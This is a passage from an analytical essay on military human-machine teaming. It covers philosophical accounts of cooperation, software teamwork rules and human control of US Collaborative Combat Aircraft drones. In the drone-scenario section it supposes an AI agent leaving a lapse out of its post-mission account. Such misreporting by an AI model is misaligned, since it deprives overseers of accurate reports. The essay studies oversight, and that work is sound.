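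With that qualification, the claim is only that humans and machines are symmetrical in function. Being equally necessary to a result doesn't give them equal standing, just as fuel doesn't have the same standing as soldiers even though an army can't move without it. The study was written for the army's research centre and doesn't necessarily reflect official policy.

The fullest defence of the word "team" is in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The report adopts a definition in which a team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. A soldier's gun, helmet and map don't count as team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding. People who report separately to the same officer don't count as a team either.

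The committee was partly answering the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who doubted that designers could deliver the perfect teammate that the word implies. It conceded that current AI fell substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate, but argued that the criteria gave designers a goal. It also noted that armed forces have long worked with animals. After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked alongside the rescuers, and nobody expected the dogs to search as people would. A dog can find a survivor its handler would miss, though the handler still gives the commands.

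The committee explicitly rejects the assumption that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equivalent in "agency, functionality, capabilities, responsibilities, or authority". It also holds that the human should generally have authority over the AI system, for ethical and practical reasons. Defenders of the vocabulary can therefore cite the committee against the critics' first premise, that such terms imply equality between people and machines.

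Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) object to the vocabulary for a different reason in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence department's technology office. They find a "deep definitional crisis" in the field and use the British ministry's wording as their example. Suppose an operator flies a drone, image-recognition software identifies a tank, and artillery destroys it. This fits the ministry's description because people, AI and a robot have been integrated effectively, but Rickli and colleagues do not consider it a team. They would require, among other things, two-way communication, tasks that shift between members, and shared mental models, meaning compatible expectations about the task and each other.

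They arrange human-machine relationships on a scale from tool through collaboration to team. They place Project Maven, a US programme that flags objects in surveillance footage, between tool and collaboration. They judged in 2024 that "loyal wingman" drones came closer to a team but weren't yet one. One human-factors expert they interviewed thought it unhelpful to hold machines to the standards of human teams.

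They complain that the word exaggerates what machines can do, which is different from saying that it exaggerates machines' rank. The definition of a human team they quote requires specific roles and a common goal but doesn't mention equal authority.

### Passages that come closest to equality

A few passages go beyond giving the machine a role. The National Academies committee lists people and AI collaborating "as equal teammates" among several possible arrangements, alongside a human supervising an AI helper and an AI system that limits what a human does. The committee is classifying possibilities, and it says in the same paragraph that the human should be in charge. The National Academies summary also proposes studying whether an AI system could serve as a team's coordinator or "human-resource manager". Such a system might tell people what to do next while remaining under someone else's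 authority.

According to *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an Australian Army journal article, making machines into teammates will mean letting certain machines exercise control, while command "remains a fundamentally human function". Command means setting the outcome, and control means coordinating forces to achieve it. A machine with control would estimate the situation and work out courses of action for itself and its teammates. Because the teams would include both humans and machines, a soldier could receive directions from a machine, and both would be under a human commander.

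CNAS comes close to the same position in its account of "delegated autonomy", in which a higher commander authorises parts of the force, "either human or machine", to choose and carry out their own course of action when communications fail. The wording treats human and machine subordinates alike, and makes the autonomy of both depend on the commander's permission.

In these texts, the commander outranks the machine in every case, but a soldier in a team that a machine coordinates might not. Asking whether the machine is the operator's equal is therefore too coarse, because the answer may depend on which person is meant. The soldier's position is the closest any of these writers come to describing equal authority between humans and machines, and critics who look only for a claim that machines equal their commanders will miss it.

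*Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 RUSI commentary by Peter Layton, makes the boldest claim, describing human-machine teams as "truly new actors" in war whose agency is the sum of human and artificial intelligence. This is Layton's own view, not the institute's. He doesn't say that humans and machines count equally within the team. He regards their thinking as fundamentally different and wants designers to choose deliberately how much weight each receives.

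Layton also argues that these teams change the nature of war, because AI has no passion, creativity or political aims. His examples don't support a claim that strong. One is Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines information from many sources to help commanders. He suggests that such software may have pushed the war towards static, positional fighting in 2023, but admits that this can't be proved. Even if it did, the kind of information commanders receive can influence them without the software being a new actor in the war.

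### Names, pictures and the first premise

Much of the remaining evidence for equality comes from titles. The British Army (2022) titled its approach to robotics "Generating Human-Machine Teams". Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, a British defence information note, ask in their subtitle how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions. The phrase could mean people who decide with a machine's help, or pairs that decide jointly. The claim in *From Tools to Teammates* depends on the words "in a functional sense", which the title leaves out.

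Chinese military writers use the phrase *renji xietong*, usually translated as "human-machine coordination". *Xietong* is also their ordinary word for coordination between arms such as infantry and artillery, so it doesn't have the personal associations of "teammate". The phrase alone doesn't show how Chinese forces divide authority between people and machines. NATO researchers have focused on human control. The National Academies committee cites a 2019 NATO working group, which held that this control is meaningful only if people have freedom of choice, enough time and the ability to predict the system's behaviour.

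Images of human-machine cooperation differ on whether the two are equal. The network diagrams of the 1990s make people and devices look interchangeable. The centaur, with its human head, suggests that the human directs the machine. The photo captions in the British concept note emphasise human oversight and judgement.

The critics' first premise is mostly wrong about what these texts state. The texts freely claim that people and machines are interdependent and have complementary strengths, and several say that machines are teammates or will be. None says that machines have the same authority as their commanders or equal responsibility for what happens. Work, the British ministry and the National Academies all put people in charge. The Australian article and CNAS do too, while allowing limited parity among subordinates. Critics infer the claim of full equality from names and images.

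There is some basis for inferring from these terms that operators and machines are equals, because the qualifications appear separately. The British ministry's statement about ethical and legal autonomy is in an annex, and the National Academies' denial of equivalence comes well into a chapter on methods and models. A reader who sees only the phrase "human-machine team" can't tell who leads it. The same terms cover a helmet display, a swarm of 80 drones and a defence that fires before anyone can react. It would be fairer to say that the vocabulary leaves the partners' standing unspecified than that it declares them equal.

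Even an explicit statement that people are in charge may describe an intention more than a working arrangement. The British Ministry of Defence warned in 2018 that if AI filters information so that only one rational option reaches the operator, the result may be "the illusion of a human made decision".

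## What cooperation requires of those who cooperate

The critics' second premise is that machines don't meet the conditions of partnership. Military definitions of a team differ too much to serve as a test. Philosophers have worked out more precise conditions, mostly from examples of people painting a house or singing a duet together.

People who cooperate can look the same as people who merely act side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered about a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In a second case, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle attributed the difference to what they intend. If that is right, a machine can cooperate only if it has intentions or something that serves the same function.

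### Bratman's conditions

The philosopher Michael Bratman wrote the account that much of this debate starts from. Bratman (1992), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, set three conditions:

- Mutual responsiveness: each participant responds to what the other intends and does.
- Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do the thing together, and not just that some private outcome comes about.
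- Commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help if the other needs help.

Suppose two people set out to paint a house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Each intends that they paint the house, but they don't share an intention, because their plans can't both succeed. Bratman therefore also requires each of them to intend that their detailed plans fit together, so happening to choose the same colour wouldn't be enough.

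In a later lecture, *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman describes five parts of a shared intention, using the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they go together. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car. Each intends that their plans fit and that they respond to one another along the way. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, only if the other does. All this is largely out in the open. The pressure to help follows from these parts, without a separate rule of kindness. A traveller who intends that they both get to Boston, and who knows that the other can't manage the luggage, would be irrational not to help.

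Even if a machine lacks one of these five parts, it doesn't follow that it can't cooperate. Bratman claims only that the five parts are enough for acting together, and allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, also restricts the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, which includes a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. A flight leader and a human wingman are closer to the orchestra, because the leader has authority over the wingman. If unequal authority ruled out cooperation, it would rule out most cooperation between soldiers.

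### The duty to tell a partner

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) asked what partners have to tell each other, and answered in formal logic as groundwork for computer systems. They contrast ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate by signs and rules without forming a team, with a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Problems arise if each driver merely intends to do their part for as long as the other does. If A realizes that A doesn't know where B lives, A has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. Considerate drivers have trouble too. When A turns, B may wrongly conclude that A has given up. If B's car develops a fault, B may be afraid to pull over in case A thinks that B now knows the way.

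To fix this, Levesque and colleagues begin with one person. A person is committed to a goal if they believe it is not yet achieved, want it to be, and go on wanting it until they believe that it is achieved or impossible. An extra clause lets them drop the goal if their reason for it disappears. For two people, it is tempting to put "mutually believe" in place of "believe", meaning that both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on. But one partner may learn privately that the goal is impossible. That partner has to give it up, while the other knows nothing and carries on. Levesque and colleagues therefore require each partner to be in one of three states:

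- The partner does not believe that the goal has been achieved, and wants it to be.
- The partner believes that it has been achieved, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- The partner believes that it never will be, and wants that to be mutually believed.

Each partner has to remain in one of these states until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. The duty to inform a partner is thus part of the commitment itself. When B recognizes the street, B has to signal before turning off.

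The definition refers to beliefs and goals but doesn't specify what they are made of. A program can satisfy it if an entry in the program's memory can count as a belief, and a state that keeps the program working until that entry changes can count as a goal. Levesque and colleagues seem to have had this in mind, since they invite readers in a footnote to read "his" as "its" where the partner is a robot.

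### Helicopters that reported to one another

The computer scientist Milind Tambe implemented the duty in software. His paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes teams of programs that flew simulated military helicopters in a commercial training simulator. In one task, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point, one or two scouts went ahead to examine the battle position, and the others moved up once the scouts had reported. Tambe's group first scripted this coordination case by case. In demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, the scripts failed in unforeseen ways. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another run, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

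Tambe replaced the scripts with STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork built on joint intentions. Each program keeps a private record of the world and a record of what the team mutually believes. Before a team task begins, the leader announces it and every subordinate confirms. If a program's private record then shows a fact that would end the task, and its team record doesn't, the program has a reason to broadcast that fact. For example, a pilot program that detects tanks on the way home sends a message that ends the planned route and gives the tanks' position, so the company evades them together instead of one pilot swerving alone.

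Broadcasting everything would clog the radio, so a program sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_mt is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C_c is the cost of sending. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the others have missed the tanks, that the confusion would cost 100 units and that a message costs 5. The expected loss from silence is 10, so the program reports the tanks. (The numbers are only for illustration, as STEAM worked with "low", "medium" and "high".) It wouldn't report passing a landmark in clear weather, because the others have almost certainly seen it and little depends on it. In Tambe's tests, programs that always communicated sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as programs that followed the rule. Programs that hardly communicated got stuck on the way to the battle position.

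When the company lost a member, STEAM's response depended on how the others' roles related to the missing one. Helicopters in formation all depended on the leader, so if it crashed, the remaining programs searched for a member with the right abilities, excluded any whose current job was critical, announced the replacement to the team and deleted the replacement's old duties. If the only scout crashed and no other helicopter could scout, the company inferred that the mission had failed and returned to base instead of waiting. This recovery relied on the others being able to tell that a helicopter was gone, but a drone that has gone silent may still be flying.

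In Tambe's account of joint intentions, everyone has to consent, and a single refusal prevents the commitment from forming. STEAM left out this requirement because Tambe deferred negotiation to future research, so a subordinate program that initially disagrees with the leader's choice conforms to it anyway. The simulated pilots had a duty to report and no way to refuse, but this arrangement still made them much better at teamwork than the scripted ones.

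### What engineers ask of a "team player"

The members of Tambe's teams were all programs that followed the same rules. Teams that include people need more, because people don't broadcast their beliefs in a fixed format. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) starts from four requirements for joint activity among people. The participants must make a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together, which obliges anyone who wants to drop out to signal it. They must also be able to predict and direct one another, and they must maintain common ground, their shared knowledge and assumptions.

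Common ground takes work even with good equipment. In an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a particular staff member had noticed it, so the commander phoned to check. *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the research organization MITRE, builds on the same idea and calls for teammates to offer help and information without being asked, which resembles Bratman's mutual support.

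Klein and colleagues turn the four requirements into ten challenges for a machine. It has to keep to the compact, model its partners' intentions, be predictable, accept direction, reveal its own status and intentions, interpret its partners' signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention and limit the effort that coordinating takes. Their example for attention is automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears its limit and they have to take over an aircraft that is hard to control. A good copilot would have mentioned the problem earlier. An alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't replace the copilot, because it usually goes off too early or too late.

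Klein and colleagues' requirements say that people in a joint activity have to be *mutually* directable, but their challenge for machines is only that "Agents must be directable". Predictability, by contrast, remains mutual. Like Tambe, they thus kept the machine's duties to its partners and dropped its power to direct them.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduced the requirements for cooperation to observability and directability. Users must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. Coactive design, which the roboticist Matthew Johnson and his colleagues later developed, adds predictability. Designers using it go through a task step by step and ask who could do each step and who could help. They then work out what each party would have to see, foresee or change for the help to be useful. The robot may need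 to observe the operator as much as the reverse. These requirements concern behaviour and displays, so a machine can meet them whether or not it intends anything.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make. They imagined that machines might one day be team members as a young child or a novice can be, literal-minded and insensitive to nuance. That comparison is dated because current language models are often good with nuance. Their warning that a more adaptable machine may be harder to predict has held up better.

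### Objections to machine teammates

Some researchers in human-robot interaction argue from studies of human teams that robots will fail as teammates. They say robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people will find them untrustworthy and reject them. This is partly a prediction about people, who may accept robots more readily than it assumes. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment with 56 people in which those who believed they were interdependent with a computer came to see themselves as a team with it. But whether people accept a machine doesn't determine whether it is a partner. The point about a sense of self is stronger, because a partner that can't represent its own limits can't warn anyone about them. Still, a machine could represent its limits by monitoring its sensors and fuel, and it is hard to see why it would need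 a self in any richer sense.

Robbins, Evans and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, raise the most important objection to the second premise. They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable independence in how it pursues its ends, but at least one human always chooses those ends. They call this relationship heteronomy, which means being governed by another. The human who chose the ends may also have different interests from the human who works beside the machine. Their main concern is the workplace, where the AI "co-worker" usually belongs to the employer.

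The argument about ends is weaker than it appears, because other people choose a soldier's ends too, sometimes down to which hill to take. Unlike a drone, though, the soldier can adopt the end, resent it or refuse it, and others can hold the soldier to account for that choice. The requirement of similar status is also questionable, since a surgeon and a first-year nurse collaborate despite their unequal status. Robbins and colleagues might reply that both are moral agents. That is true, but it makes moral agency the requirement, rather than status in the ordinary sense. They also allow that the parties need only *behave* as if they were of similar status, which leaves more room for capable machines than the rest of their argument suggests.

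Sarkar (2023) objects on different grounds in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, arguing that calling AI a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to the people whose labour went into it, many of them in the Global South, and obscures an often exploitative arrangement between the producers of AI and its consumers. Sarkar prefers to call AI a tool or an instrument. Even if this objection is right, it leaves the second premise intact, since a machine might meet every condition of cooperation and still depend on badly paid work. Calling AI a tool might also hide that labour just as well, as Chasin argued about machines presented as servants. Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, also objects to "copilot" and "teammate", and suspects that the whole framing is misguided.

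### Cooperation without shared intentions

Several philosophers think that accounts like Bratman's are too demanding even for people. Blomberg argues that participants can cooperate without having intentions about one another's intentions, provided they act as if pursuing the goal that a single, properly functioning body would have if they were its parts. In *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022) go further by not relying on any particular mental state. They start from collective goals, which are outcomes to which several actions are directed together, not just individually. For example, when two people carry a table through a door, neither person's effort alone gets it through.

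An account of this kind can apply to machines. Ships that pool their radar data and divide up the incoming missiles to intercept have a collective goal in roughly this sense, so the Navy's name "Cooperative Engagement Capability" would be accurate. Ordinary traffic still doesn't qualify, because the drivers have no outcome in common. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* likewise treats collaboration between people and AI as real, and proposes judging it by how well each party monitors the other. Actions that are each correct can have bad consequences when nobody checks how they combine.

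On the thin account, the word "cooperation" offers very little reassurance. A pilot who hears that a drone will cooperate may expect it to notice trouble and to give warning before it leaves, but the drone could do neither and still cooperate in the thin sense. Defenders of the military vocabulary can use the word this way, but they can't then assume that the machine will meet the expectations that come with the thick meaning.

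### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a pilot tells a drone to screen the pilot's aircraft, which means flying ahead, between the aircraft and the likely direction of attack, and warning of anything that approaches. Ten minutes later the data link fails in both directions. The pilot then turns south to avoid a radar that the drone hasn't detected.

The first case is a scripted drone, programmed to hold its course for two minutes after the last signal and then fly to an agreed point. While the link works, the drone is responsive in a limited way, adjusting its position whenever the pilot turns. After the link fails, it flies straight on and no longer screens the pilot's aircraft if the pilot turns. The pilot knows the script and can still plan around the drone, so only the pilot remains responsive.

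The drone isn't committed to the joint activity in Bratman's sense. Its program specifies what position to hold relative to another aircraft, but not what the screen is for, so it can't look for another way to protect the pilot. It won't give mutual support either, unless a designer foresaw the kind of help needed.

The duty to inform is more awkward, because Levesque and colleagues set aside cases in which communication is impossible. They do suggest that partners can avoid disagreements by agreeing in advance on an expiry date for the commitment, which also helps here. The two-minute rule is an attempt at this, and it works if both sides detect the silence at the same moment. If only the drone's receiver had failed, the pilot would still be getting the drone's reports and might assume that the screen was in place until the drone turned away. An agreed clock time would avoid the misunderstanding,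 but it would also end the screen when nothing was wrong.

The scripted drone does best on predictability. Two minutes after the silence begins, the pilot knows where it is heading.

A current AI agent running the drone could explain its plans, ask questions and object. This example assumes it can also fly the aircraft well, which skill with language doesn't guarantee. It can't talk to the pilot once the link is down, so much of the benefit comes earlier. Before take-off it might ask whether to stay with the pilot or go home if they lose contact, or object that the planned screen leaves the pilot's left side open. This is the goal negotiation Klein and colleagues asked for, and it makes the pilot's and the drone's plans more likely to fit together.

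After the link fails, the agent can still observe the pilot. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Towards Game-Theoretic Human-Machine Teaming*, Timothy Molloy describes a foot patrol whose soldiers all suddenly stop. A machine that treats this as a random event and carries on commits what Molloy calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, mistaking a deliberate act for an accident of nature. It ought to consider that the soldiers may have heard something its sensors can't detect. Similarly, an agent that sees the pilot turn south could infer a threat and move the screen, responding to the pilot's intention as well as the pilot's position.

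The agent could also improvise a message. For example, it might fly back into view and rock the drone's wings to show that it is still escorting the pilot. Partners usually reach mutual belief by communicating, but Levesque and colleagues note that they may not need to when they are present together. If a threat appeared that no plan had covered, the agent could work out how to help.

It is harder to say whether this amounts to *commitment*. Bratman identifies intentions by their function, which is to persist, rule out conflicting options and create pressure to find means. An agent that maintains the screen, passes up a tempting target off to one side and replans when blocked meets these conditions. This won't persuade someone who thinks that intending also requires consciousness, though Bratman's conditions don't include it. The practical worry is reliability, because an agent that *can*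 report having lost sight of the pilot for four minutes might still omit it from its account afterwards, and only testing would show how often.

The agent is less predictable than the script. The pilot cannot ask what it has done and has to guess whether it followed the turn, went home or stayed to watch the original threat, any of which would be sensible. Two experienced human pilots face the same problem and solve it with training, shared habits and a standard procedure for lost contact. A pilot might reasonably want the more capable machine to follow the two-minute script too, because in that situation it would be a better partner if it used less of its judgement.

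### A stake and the standing to refuse

Greater capability can thus supply most of what Bratman, Levesque and Klein describe, but not a stake in the outcome. If the screen fails, the pilot may die. The drone may be destroyed, but as far as anyone knows the loss falls on the air force that paid for it. Whether any AI system has interests of its own is an open question, and how well a drone flies is not evidence either way.

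The pilot owes the drone less support than human wingmen expect from each other. The pilot has reason to help the drone do its job, perhaps by turning to restore the link, because the screen depends on the drone. But armed forces want such drones partly so that they can lose them instead of people, so a pilot who took a serious risk to save one would be making a mistake. This limit on mutual support comes from the human side, so no improvement in the machine removes it.

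Cooperation doesn't strictly require a stake in the outcome. On Bratman's account, partners can take part for quite different reasons, and mutual obligations aren't essential. Among people, though, a shared stake gives some assurance that a partner will be careful. With a machine, that assurance has to come from something else, such as testing. A stake also gives partners grounds for complaint. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a joint commitment entitles each partner to rebuke the other for neglecting a role or sharing the spoils unfairly. A drone receives no share of the spoils, so it has no grounds for the second complaint.

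An agent may have the ability to refuse a command without having standing to do so. Designers can easily make an agent decline certain commands, and a current agent may raise an objection nobody anticipated. But it has standing only if others must respect or at least answer its refusal, and can't properly deal with it by changing the agent's settings. A human wingman who rejects a plainly unlawful order has standing, and a commander who punished the refusal could face an inquiry. Law and military institutions grant the wingman this standing, which doesn't depend on flying skill.

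A recent model of military teamwork shows how easily designers include explanation and leave standing out. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a human and an AI agent who plan a strike on an air-defence network, explain their reasoning to each other and learn from each other. They write that each should be able to intervene in the other's actions. In the equations, however, only the AI agent's authority varies. It changes at the rate

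k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where T is the human's trust in the agent, S is their shared awareness of the situation and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. With the starting values in the example, this comes to 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so the agent's authority grows at first. Later in the simulation trust collapses and the authority drops sharply. The numbers are assumptions, so the result isn't evidence about real teams. But the structure is telling, because the agent's authority is on loan and the model has no variable for the human's.

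Human partners, too, can cooperate without each having a full say in what they do together. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that nobody may leave a shared activity or substantially change it without the others' agreement. That standard seems too strict, because it implies that a flight leader who calls off a mission without asking the wingman wasn't acting together with the wingman. Soldiers cooperate under orders, with a limited right to refuse them.

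The second premise is therefore true of the scripted drone on every account of cooperation except those that require little of the partners. It is already weak as a claim about cooperation when an agent can negotiate a plan, follow its partner's intentions and report its own failures, and it will probably get weaker. It still holds as a claim about equal partnership, but mainly because nobody has given the machine standing. Standing is a matter of authority and responsibility, so the premise adds little to what critics already claim about both.

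## Control: who can start, redirect and stop the machine

The first half of the critics' third premise is that people and machines have unequal control. Control here means the power to start a machine, redirect it while it is working and stop it. It depends formally on who has the right to give the order, and practically on whether the order arrives in time and has its intended effect. Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the US Air Force drones meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters, are a good test case because "collaborative" is part of their name.

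One can ask who could have started, changed or stopped each step of a drone flight, despite Kropp and Renner's objection that joint action leaves no separate shares to compare.

The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury, whose prototypes have a "Y" in front of the name. The Air Force wants them to begin entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Until they enter service, the evidence about control comes from tests and stated plans.

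### From the order to the missile

A live-fire test in July 2026 shows most clearly who does what. A YFQ-44A drone took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to an Anduril vice president in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the company's software received a target track, an operator tasked the drone to engage the target, and the drone fired as instructed. The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data, so the test didn't show how well anyone could tell friend from enemy.

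The operator decided that the drone should fire. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states as a rule that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon belongs "exclusively" to a human operator. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, says that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

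These two statements are compatible if a person picks the target and sets limits, and the software then handles the remaining steps up to launch. How much the person has decided depends on the limits, which the release doesn't describe. The software has very little left to decide if the order is "this aircraft, within the next thirty seconds", but a great deal if it is "any aircraft in this area that gives no friendly signal", which is close to the standing order that Work described in 2015. The rule about human decisions seems to exclude the second kind of order, but it doesn't specify how broad an order can be before it is excluded.

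Operators also have much more control over some of a drone's software than over the rest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* distinguishes flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot and keeps the aircraft flying, from mission autonomy, which turns a person's basic directions into specific manoeuvres. An operator can tell a drone to turn south, but that command can't correct an autopilot that has the wrong centre of gravity. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics updated the software and resumed flights in May. The autopilot was thus controlled mainly by engineers, who could change it between flights.

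The person giving orders during a flight can be on the ground rather than in a nearby fighter. In February 2026, a YFQ-42A carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). In a later exercise with the YFQ-44A, airmen from an operational unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled the drone on every flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

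The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to pass drones to one another mid-mission. The right to retask a drone would then move from one person to another, and the drone would have no part in the decision. A botched handover could leave two operators each thinking the other was in charge. Comparing a person with a machine tends to leave out this problem of control among people.

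### What pilots have done so far

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight, the closest any announced test has come to the planned use. The drone's software turned the pilot's directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to D'Urso, the pilot directed a single drone. Crewed fighters had already flown beside both types of drone that summer without controlling them, so a photograph of a fighter and a drone in formation doesn't show that the pilot is controlling the drone.

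*F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an earlier demonstration, which General Atomics announced in May 2026. The F-35 was on the ground, though the headline doesn't make that clear. Its pilot sat in the cockpit and used a tablet to send commands, including tactical manoeuvres and new coordinates. They went through a satellite in low orbit to an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stands in for the new ones. The drone sent back responses along with its location, altitude and speed. The test showed that a pilot could redirect a drone from far beyond the horizon, but not that the pilot could do so while flying a fighter.

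F-22 pilots directed an MQ-20 from the air in October 2025 and February 2026. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) calls the fighter in the February test "the command aircraft" and the messages it sent "teaming commands". The second phrase fits well, because the teaming consisted largely of the pilot giving commands and the MQ-20 executing them.

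The F-16 tests announced in July 2026 put the person much closer to the controls. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, described a standard F-16 with added equipment that lets an AI agent fly it while a pilot sits in the cockpit and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing. The pilot can feel the aircraft move and take over without a data link, neither of which an F-22 pilot can do with a YFQ-44A. Evidence that people can safely supervise the F-16 therefore doesn't transfer directly to the drone.

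Tests with several AI-flown F-16s were still only planned in July. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that drones had flown together by November. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew them in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Drones that can keep formation by themselves need many fewer orders from the pilot. Directing a group of them in a real fight, from a fighter that is itself under attack, is still a goal.

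### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers have long tried to measure how control is divided. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a scale of ten levels. In its usual later wording, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
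4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer does everything and ignores the person.

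A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upward, the computer acts before anyone can object, though a person who is told about the action may still be able to interrupt what follows.

The scale works well for a single decision but badly for an aircraft, which does many things at once. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A collision alarm, for example, automates the first two stages heavily and leaves the driver to brake. Parasuraman and colleagues advised particular caution in automating the choice of action where a mistake would have serious consequences.

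The table applies both schemes to a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The levels are estimates based on public descriptions of the tests and would change with the mission.

| Stage | Function | Who does it | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Taking in a target track | Software | 7 or 8 |
| Analysing information | Judging what the track represents | Probably shared | Uncertain |
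| Choosing an action | Setting the mission and picking a target | A person, perhaps with suggestions | 1 to 4 |
| Choosing an action | Deciding to release a weapon | A person | 5 at most |
| Choosing an action | Picking a manoeuvre to fulfil a directive | Software | 7 |
| Carrying out an action | Running the firing sequence | Software, within set limits | 7 |
| Carrying out an action | Keeping the aircraft stable | Autopilot | 8 or higher |

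The drone thus has low automation where a person decides whether to shoot and high automation almost everywhere else. Averaging the levels would hide which decisions are automated. Suppose one drone steers itself (level 9) but a person picks its targets (level 1), while another picks its own targets (level 9) but a person steers it (level 1). Both would average level 5.

In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025), a former Navy pilot, rates the drones on a different scale, between 3 ("conditional" automation) and 4 ("high" automation). Moscioni then quotes a more useful description from DARPA, in which a person may set the overall strategy, choose targets and select weapons, while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre and engagement tactics. DARPA wrote that a person "may" perform the higher functions, which is weaker than the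 Air Force's rule that a person must decide on weapon release.

The stages also show where the machine has influence without authority. If the software misclassifies an airliner at the analysis stage, the operator, who alone can approve a shot, may approve shooting it down. That problem has more to do with decisions, the next premise to test, than with control.

### Tight orders and loose orders

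A pilot with the right to command a drone still has to choose how closely to command it. Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot, uses human formations as the model in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, a report for the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank. Penney distinguishes directive control, which specifies the action, from descriptive control, which specifies the result and leaves the method open. A flight leader uses directive control when telling an inexperienced wingman to turn around at once because an enemy missile can reach them, and descriptive control when sending a trusted wingman to investigate a possible threat alone.

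Descriptive control saves the leader effort but makes surprises more likely. In one set of industry simulations that Penney cites, a swarm of drones bunched together on the way to its target, so that drones on the outside were lost but those in the middle got through. This achieved the aim, but by a method that a commander might not have approved.

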